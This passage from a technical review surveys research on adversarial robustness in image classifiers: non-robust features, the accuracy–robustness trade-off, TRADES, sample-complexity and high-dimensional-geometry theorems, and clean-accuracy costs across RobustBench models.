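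The limit can be worked out from 1,000 examples, of which 950 have a sturdy feature that matches the label and 50 have one that doesn't. When the attacker reverses the weak features of one of the 950, the result looks just like a clean example of the other class whose sturdy feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked example right only as often as it gets such clean examples wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes ten mistakes on the 1,000 examples. Robustness is highest if all ten are among the 50, which makes the error rate on those 20%. Under attack, the classifier then gets 20% of the 950 right, which is 190, and none of the other 50.

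The theorem holds however much data the classifier learns from, but only when all of its conditions are met. If p = 1, the sturdy feature alone gives perfect clean and robust accuracy, so the limit disappears. The theorem also sets no limit for budgets below 2η. It applies only to data with this structure, so it can't show that photographs involve the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

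A second theorem shows that ordinary training can fail to find a robust classifier even when a reasonable one exists. It assumes that η is at least 4/√d, which is 0.04 for 10,000 weak features, and that p is at most 0.975. Ordinary training of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, then gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2η. Training the same classifier on its worst-case loss gives an accuracy of p on both clean and attacked examples, for any budget below 1.

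Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers that tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less predictive pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

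Su and colleagues cite a simple model of this trade-off as a possible explanation for their results on 18 ImageNet networks. They suggest that greater sensitivity helps a network distinguish similar classes, such as dog breeds, but also lets smaller perturbations change its answer.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested directly whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features, because a mathematical model can't show this. If an adversarial perturbation contains information about the class it imitates, a new network should be able to learn that class from perturbations alone.

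They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, then perturbed each training picture until this network assigned it a chosen wrong class. The perturbations had a Euclidean size of at most 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by a little over two levels out of 255. They then labelled each picture with the chosen wrong class, so a picture that a person would still easily recognise as a bird might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

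In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each picture. In another, they always used the next class in the list, so every bird was labeled "cat". They repeated both on a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals, using a budget of 3.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
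| Perturbed, with the next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, but the baseline is less clear for the ImageNet subset because more than half of the original classes are dog breeds.

Gabriel Goh pointed out a weakness in the random-label result. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network might learn from that. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this leakage can happen and say that they designed the next-class version partly to rule it out. In that version, the visible shape of a bird always goes with the label "cat". A network that learned shapes would therefore call normal birds cats and score close to zero on the test, so the actual score of 43.7% must come mostly from something other than shape.

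Ilyas and colleagues' controls support this reading. When they computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should leave few non-robust features in them, test accuracy with next-class labels fell from 43.7% to 5.8%. The network trained on these control images had learned the shapes, since it scored 65.5% when the researchers also shifted the test labels by one class. The network from the main experiment scored only 16.2% on the shifted labels, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the shapes. With random labels, accuracy in the control was 25.2%, well above chance, which suggests that leakage contributed to the 63.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected pictures, the main experiment's networks scored 44% after training with next-class labels and 55% after training with random labels, so the results weren't peculiar to the original test set.

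In the comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggests that the new network may be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that would give good accuracy on normal pictures only if those features were useful there, as Engstrom and colleagues claim.

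The explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between models. If fragile features belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. When an architecture learned more from these pictures, ordinarily trained networks of that architecture were also easier to fool with adversarial examples from the ResNet-50.

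### Rebuilding the training pictures from robust features

If non-robust features make networks fragile, removing them from the training pictures should make networks more robust without adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this removal with an adversarially trained network. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer before the output responded almost as it did to the original. The rebuilt picture kept the original's label. It mostly contained the features the robust network used, because any other patterns came from the random starting picture and had no relation to the label. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures with an ordinary network instead.

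The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean test pictures and under PGD attacks at two Euclidean budgets.

| Training method | Training pictures | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial | original | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

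Networks trained on the two rebuilt sets had similar clean accuracy, but at a budget of 0.25 one kept 48.2% accuracy and the other almost none. Training data can therefore greatly affect robustness while hardly changing clean accuracy. But at a budget of 0.5, rebuilding the data recovered less than a third of the robustness of adversarial training. Part of the shortfall arose because the rebuilt pictures look different from normal ones. At 0.25, the more robust network kept 62.5% accuracy on rebuilt test pictures and 48.3% on normal ones.

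Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how robust such networks are. After ordinary training on a rebuilt dataset, accuracy was about 12% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255 on each pixel value. They conclude that robust features alone are not enough for a robust network. At a Euclidean budget of 0.5, however, their AutoAttack accuracy was 18.9%, fairly close to the 21.9% in the original experiment. The two groups' measurements mostly agree, and much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of budget and how much robustness each group considers meaningful.

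### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any features that another network could learn from. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design. His attack moves a picture towards the wrong class for the target while keeping the other ten correct. In symbols, it minimises

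L( f, x, wrong class ) + average over i of L( fᵢ, x, right class )

where f is the target and f₁ … f₁₀ are the other networks. The second term removes any change that would also mislead the others, such as making a dog's background bluer because aeroplanes usually appear against a blue sky.

Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these examples. The table gives the results for a budget of 8/255.

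| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Test accuracy after training on relabelled pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same, with test labels shifted by one class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

His attack fools the target network almost every time, but a new network trained on the resulting pictures learns nothing about the true classes. Instead, it learns to match the visible shapes to their shifted labels. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one network, which he calls bugs.

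The PGD column also weakens one part of the original result. With Nakkiran's settings, a network trained on ordinary PGD examples followed the shapes more often than the perturbations (40.4% against 23.7%), whereas the network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment followed the perturbations more often. The networks and budgets differed, so how strongly a network prefers fragile features seems to depend on such choices. In both studies, the network still learned something from those features.

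A second demonstration uses data without non-robust features. Nakkiran generated all-black and all-white pictures with slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even when an attacker changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Yet a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such pictures, including the wrong labels, failed on almost every test picture after a change of only 0.01. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the training set, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

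Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do that models would stay fragile even if every bug were fixed. They argue that other adversarial examples transfer between models because the models share features, so they also take the failure of Nakkiran's examples to transfer as support for their account.

The reply is consistent with both sets of results, but it does not establish how much of a network's fragility comes from each cause. That proportion affects what we can infer from a clean score. Better training might reduce fragility from overfitting as it raises clean accuracy, but fragility from useful features would tend to grow if the extra accuracy came from relying on more of them.

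### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues also object to calling these patterns features. They argue that a truly useful feature should help in more than one kind of learning, as shapes and colours do. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from robust and non-robust features and trained networks on these pictures in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others were contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts; and diffusion, in which it removes noise. They then put a simple classifier on top of each network to measure how well the learned features distinguished the classes.

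Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training reached on normal pictures. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained in different ways. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

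This does little to weaken the explanation for ordinary classifiers, which requires only that a shortcut raise accuracy in training with labels. But it does narrow the explanation's scope, because if fragile patterns depend on how a network learned as well as on the data, results from ordinary classifiers may not carry over to models whose backbones learned without labels.

### Small mixtures in the weights

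Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, offer an account in which the fragile part of a network contributes almost nothing to its accuracy. They assume that each picture combines a small number of building blocks from a large collection, plus some noise:

x = M · z + noise

The columns of M are the building blocks, and each entry of z is the amount of one block in the picture. Most entries are zero because a picture contains only a few of the blocks. The label depends on a weighted sum of the entries of z.

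During training, each unit in the network comes to respond to particular blocks. Gradient descent also gives each unit a very small weight on an enormous number of other blocks, because every update follows the average relation between the pictures and their labels. Allen-Zhu and Li call these small weights a dense mixture.

A made-up example shows why the residue is harmless on clean pictures but dangerous under attack. Suppose a unit's mixture gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 10,000 blocks, which are all at right angles to one another. A clean picture contains 50 blocks, each with strength +1 or −1 at random. Their contributions mostly cancel, so the mixture typically changes the unit's response by 0.01 × √50, or about 0.07. An attacker who adds 0.01 of every block changes the response by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, about 14 times as much. The Euclidean size of that perturbation is only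 a seventh of the picture's.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for certain data of this kind, ordinary training gives a two-layer network nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training then makes the same network almost perfectly robust by removing the mixtures, a process they call feature purification. The mixtures come from the data and the training procedure rather than from a network's random starting weights, which would explain why attacks transfer between separately trained networks.

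They also found signs of purification in real networks. For most units in AlexNet and ResNet-34, the weights after ordinary and adversarial training pointed in nearly the same direction, with typical similarity above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Both differed greatly from the starting weights, with typical similarity below 0.2. Adversarial training thus seems to adjust existing features slightly rather than replace them.

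The two accounts differ on how much clean accuracy a classifier loses by becoming robust. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that gives up its fragile features loses accuracy because they carried real information. In the theory of Allen-Zhu and Li, removing the mixtures barely affects clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor indicator of robustness. Their ResNet-34 experiment doesn't match the theory that closely. The network had more than 80% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy after ordinary training, and more than 65% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy after adversarial training. A drop in clean accuracy of that size would be surprising if the removed parts had contributed nothing, although adversarial training may also lower accuracy in other ways.

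### Tests from 2026

Recent work supports the existence of non-robust features but doesn't settle how much they matter. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) returns to the datasets of Ilyas and colleagues and finds that ordinary training on the robust set gives meaningful clean and robust accuracy, and that networks can learn non-robust features even when the robust ones point to the wrong class. It also separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't, in effect accepting Nakkiran's point. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim that useful non-robust features exist from everyday photographs to medical scans.

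*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses synthetic data in which the researchers know in advance which features are robust. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinarily trained models did, and the dropped features were exactly the non-robust ones. This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, who hold that adversarial training mostly cleans up features without removing them, but each result depends on how the data was built. The 2026 paper's data contains non-robust features from the start, while with Allen-Zhu and Li's data the fragile part appears only during training. Neither result shows which dataset better describes photographs.

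The paper also connects non-robust features with superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that adversarial examples exploit this overlap and that adversarial training reduces it. The 2026 paper attributes the reduction to the network having fewer features to store, so fewer have to overlap.

Fragile features can also lower accuracy on some clean images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features. Such features may therefore raise average accuracy while causing errors on particular images.

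### What the explanation predicts for detectors

All these experiments used classifiers or synthetic data. The 3D detection studies by Xie and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues measured how much damage attacks do, but neither tested whether the features under attack were useful on clean images. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a bird's-eye-view map contains redundant features. This differs from the useful-features explanation because it attributes the weakness to the detector's design and doesn't require those features to improve the detector's score on clean images.

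Researchers could adapt the next-class experiment to distance. They would perturb driving images until an ordinary detector placed every object 20% too far away, then train a new detector with those false distances as labels. On clean images, the new detector should place objects about 20% too far away if it learned from visible cues such as apparent size, and at roughly the right distance if it learned from the perturbations. Repeating the experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained detector would provide the same control as before.

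The explanation also predicts that detectors with the same pretrained backbone should share weaknesses, and that hardening the backbone should help all of them. Both predictions held in earlier tests on two-dimensional detectors. But feature purification predicts the same results, since a shared backbone would carry the same mixtures. These tests therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts.

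Under this explanation, a design change that lets a detector use more fragile cues should raise the clean score and lower the adversarial score, while one that adds robust information should raise both. Xie and colleagues' results include both outcomes, and researchers can explain either one after the fact by classing the new information as fragile or robust. To predict the outcome, they would need to measure how fragile a detector's new features are before they attack the whole detector. For example, they could check how well each feature still indicates an object's class or distance after a small perturbation.

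## Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Researchers who say that accuracy and robustness conflict may mean any of three things:

- Ordinary training does not reward robustness, so a model can become more accurate without becoming harder to attack.
- Today's methods for making a model robust lower its clean accuracy.
- No model could be both highly accurate and highly robust.

There is strong evidence that ordinary training does not make models robust and that current methods for improving robustness usually reduce accuracy. Mathematicians can construct data on which no model is both accurate and robust, but nobody has shown that photographs have this property.

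### What ordinary training leaves out

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered pictures small:

minimise over θ: average of L(θ, x, y)

This formula doesn't depend on how the network classifies pictures close to x, so the loss can be low even if the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to another, is very close to almost every picture.

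Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, showed that ordinary training can make a perfect network less robust. The network had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, where the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The researchers started one network from weights that classified every point correctly, then trained it further. Its average loss fell, but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 training steps they could find adversarial examples. The average loss can keep falling as the network grows more confident on typical points, even if it starts to misclassify a few rare ones.

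Ordinary training can still produce some robustness by accident. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained two ordinary networks on MNIST, with clean accuracies of 99.2% and 99.5%. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the smaller network had 59.8% accuracy and the larger one 86.0%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, their ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack.

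### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training puts the attacker into the formula:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as an outer minimisation over an inner maximisation. For each batch, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on every picture against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures. Because the weights have changed, it computes new perturbations for the next batch. Retraining a 3D detector on a fixed set of camouflaged cars doesn't update the attack in this way, so the detector may learn only that one pattern.

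The repeated attacks make adversarial training expensive. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put it at typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Their paper also splits a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered pictures that the model gets wrong, and it is the only error that a clean score measures. The boundary error is the share that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The boundary error therefore equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 6.2% and a boundary error of 93.8%.

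Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ: average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the original picture and x′ is an attacked version within the budget. The first term rewards the right answer on the original. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the two outputs, which pushes the boundary away from the pictures. This second term doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures.

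The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as they changed this weight. They attacked the model using 20 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of about 8/255. The two errors are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
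| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 16.2% | 34.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

Across all ten weights tested, each increase lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy per point of robust accuracy gained also grows steadily. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses 4 points of clean accuracy, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and loses two. This is the clearest evidence that present methods trade one for the other, because the network, the data and the attack stay the same throughout. The size of the loss depends on the task, though. On MNIST, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

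Zhang and colleagues also give an example where the conflict is unavoidable. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into pieces of width ε and label them alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move a point into a neighbouring piece. A classifier that labels every point positive has an error of 50% with or without an attacker. The two classes touch, so no classifier does well on both measures.

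### The extra data that robustness needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a different obstacle, which applies even when an accurate and robust classifier exists. In their model, each example consists of d numbers:

x = y · θ + noise

The label y is +1 or −1, and θ is a fixed pattern, with Euclidean length √d, that the learner doesn't know. The noise is Gaussian and independent in each of the d numbers, with a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). Under these assumptions, a single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy.

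In an invented example, d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 29% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

With one training example, each weight is mostly noise. On a clean input, the noise largely cancels, so the classifier is nearly always right. An attacker shifts every input number against the sign of its weight, even where the weight is pure noise, and the effects add up as in the linear model at the start. Averaging more examples removes noise from the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

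Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid the need for more data. With fewer than about a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any method's average robust accuracy is barely better than chance. Their proof uses an attacker who estimates the pattern θ from the training examples and subtracts the estimate from each positive example or adds it to each negative one. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the training examples. One such perturbation works against every model trained on those examples, which is another possible reason why attacks transfer. When the budget is very small, below 0.025 in the invented example, one training example is enough for robustness too.

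Accuracy and robustness don't conflict in this model, because with enough data the same classifier achieves both. But clean accuracy reaches its ceiling with less data, and after that it doesn't show whether the learner has seen enough data to be robust.

Real networks show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that fitted the training pictures even under attack. On test pictures, its clean accuracy was about 87%, but its robust accuracy was only 47%. They also varied the amount of training data on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, and found that clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer pictures than robust accuracy did.

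How much extra training data a model needs to be robust depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied examples in which every number is +1 or −1. Rounding each number to the nearer of these values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a similar thresholding step greatly reduced the data needed there, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

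### Rare errors in many dimensions

The sphere experiments of Gilmer and colleagues show that errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to typical inputs. One of their networks, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Yet when the researchers used a gradient attack to move points along the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

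They prove a limit that holds for every model. If a model classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this gives 0.10 for an accuracy of 99% and 0.21 for an accuracy of 99.9999%. A model with 10,000 times fewer errors can be only about twice as robust.

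The limit arises because most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to any equator. The average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single round cap. But even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, so it is close to most points on the sphere.

This limits robustness but doesn't create a trade-off with accuracy, because on the spheres a model can become much more robust only by making fewer errors. The limit disappears for a model that makes no errors. For example, a simple rule that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre is always right, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15.

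With unlimited training data, a small network suited to the task found a perfect solution. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers, which must all lie between 0.59 and 1 for the network to make no errors anywhere. After training on only a million points, most of the numbers were outside this range, but the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points. Classifying typical points correctly mainly requires the average of the numbers to be about right, so the network's clean accuracy did not reveal the individual errors.

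Related theorems apply beyond Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if a class takes up enough of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere is close to that class, whatever the shape of the class boundary. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) presents its bounds as a strict generalisation of Gilmer and colleagues' result.

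On real images, ordinary networks are probably less robust than their error rates allow. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors containing 1% of the data, at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so in principle it could become much more robust without first becoming more accurate. Schmidt and colleagues add that the sphere task depends on a single number, the radius. They suspect that it is hard to learn robustly because of the networks used rather than a lack of information in the data.

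### Why photographs may allow both

If pictures of different classes lie far enough apart, a model can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues measured the per-pixel distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from each training picture to the nearest training picture of another class. If this distance is always at least 2ε, a classifier can withstand every change of up to ε. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset and the accuracy before and after ten steps of PGD. The TRADES networks all use a weight of 6. Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

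| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance | Ordinary network | TRADES network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.5% → 86.0% | 99.6% → 98.7% |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 95.9% → 2.7% | 91.8% → 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 93.8% → 0.0% | 84.5% → 48.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 93.5% → 7.9% | 88.9% → 82.1% |

In all four datasets, the distance between classes is at least three times the perturbation budget, excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The budget for Restricted ImageNet is about a third of the usual 4/255, but its classes would be far enough apart at 4/255 as well.

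If classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A change smaller than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the answer stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because it concerns data whose classes overlap.

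This classifier can't be built in practice, because it needs the distance to every possible picture of a class, and a training set contains only some of them. Pictures outside these datasets may also lie closer to another class than any pair inside them. The per-pixel distance is only the largest difference in any pixel value, so two photographs of the same car could be as far apart as a car and a lorry. The measurements show that the classes don't overlap within the perturbation budget, but not that a model can learn a robust boundary between them.

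*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a perfectly robust classifier can exist but be unlearnable. For any training set size, there are families of data for which such a classifier exists and a learner can easily reach 100% clean accuracy, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. The existence of a robust classifier therefore doesn't guarantee that better training will find it, though photographs may be easier than the data in the proof.

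Yang and colleagues' own results also show that the distance between classes doesn't determine how much clean accuracy a model loses when trained for robustness. In both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance between classes is about seven times the perturbation budget. Training with TRADES didn't reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but it reduced it by nine points on CIFAR-10.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" attributes the remaining gap between accuracy and robustness to two weaknesses in training. Methods that preserve clean accuracy produce networks whose outputs change too steeply around each picture. Robust methods reduce this steepness, from 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 13 for the TRADES one, but their networks do much worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training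 pictures and 44% on test pictures.

To narrow this second gap, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% on clean pictures and from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack, so training can improve both scores at once. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10. The TRADES network with the highest robust accuracy there reached 52.3% under attack and 84.7% on clean pictures, still nine points below the ordinary network's clean accuracy. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

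### The cost in published models

Bunzel compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture to estimate how much robustness has reduced clean accuracy in practice. The table gives the average loss in percentage points and the scores of the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like CIFAR-10's, but in a hundred classes.

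| Benchmark and budget | Models | Average loss | Average loss, exact matches only | Most robust model, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 93.6% → 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% → 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 75.1% → 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 78.8% → 62.1% |

Bunzel compared published scores and did not retrain or retest the networks. Of the 184 models with a match, 94 have only an approximate one, usually because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact architecture. Some of the paper's figure captions contradict its tables. One caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 models, but their average in the tables is 87.5%. The numbers above come from the tables and the main text, which agree on these scores.

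The 17.5-point loss on CIFAR-100 is probably an overestimate. Bunzel places the most robust CIFAR-100 model 20.2 points below a similar ordinary network, which implies that the ordinary network has 95.3% accuracy, the same figure the paper gives for that network on CIFAR-10. A closely related ordinary network has only 80.75% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The 14.0-point loss from exact matches is more credible, though it covers just ten models.

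Other choices may make the loss of accuracy look too small. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 had extra training data. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with the original recipes, although improved versions were available. At least three robust models beat the ordinary models they were matched with, but none by more than 0.4 points, and two of those three matches were approximate. Published models therefore support the claim that robustness usually reduces accuracy with present methods, but they can't show that the loss is unavoidable.

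### Why the most robust models are often more accurate

Among adversarially trained models, those with higher robust accuracy tend to have higher clean accuracy too. Bunzel gives the average clean accuracy of the ten most robust models on each benchmark and of all models together, from which the average for the remaining models can be calculated.

| Benchmark and budget | Ten most robust models | All other models |
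|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 93.8% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 74.9% | 63.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.9% | 70.7% |

The most robust models are more accurate on all four benchmarks, by 4 to 11 points. Bunzel doesn't report a correlation, and these averages are not enough to calculate one, but they fit the strong positive correlation among adversarially trained two-dimensional detectors.

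This need not contradict the TRADES experiment, in which clean accuracy fell every time robust accuracy rose, because Zhang and colleagues changed only the weight on robustness and kept the network and training data the same. The models on RobustBench come from different years and also differ in architecture, size and training data, and improvements in these can raise both scores. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' larger TRADES network had 84.9% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 56.4% under 1,000 steps of PGD. The most robust model from 2024 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% under AutoAttack, which is generally a harder test than PGD. Training that newer model with more emphasis on clean accuracy would probably still reduce its robustness.

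The positive relation between clean accuracy and robustness on Croce and colleagues' leaderboard also doesn't carry over to ordinary models, which haven't been trained against attacks. Every model on the leaderboard has had some of this training, so a higher clean score there may be a sign that the training worked well.

### Larger models and more data

According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of newly published robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The best accuracy among ordinary models rose from 87.5% to 91.0%, so the gap shrank from about 25 points to about 14. Most of this progress can't have come from extra training images, because 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used none. But the mix of architectures changed from year to year, so the averages don't isolate the effect of better training methods.

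Part of the remaining gap under attack may come from the attacked images rather than the models. An attack within the budget could make a small CIFAR-10 picture ambiguous even to people, and then the original label would no longer be a fair test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) therefore examined the limits of robustness with both human evaluations and scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to factors such as model size and the amount of data.

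A more recent scaling result sounds encouraging but concerns a different kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models ranging from ResNet-50 to DINOv2-G, a much larger encoder. It fits the average success rate of attacks, in percent, with the formula

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of weights)

Each tenfold increase in size thus lowers the success rate by about 13 points. But the average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects and two benchmarks of altered images, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these uses the model's gradients to search for the most damaging change. The result therefore bears more on the link between clean accuracy and resistance to corruption than on worst-case attacks, and it doesn't show that a larger ordinary model would withstand PGD.

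Researchers are still looking for ways to reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes one method and compares it with seven earlier ones meant to improve clean accuracy. One of the seven averages the loss on clean and attacked images, and another is TRADES with a low weight on robustness. As of Bunzel's comparison in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard can't show whether work from 2025 and 2026 has improved on its best scores.
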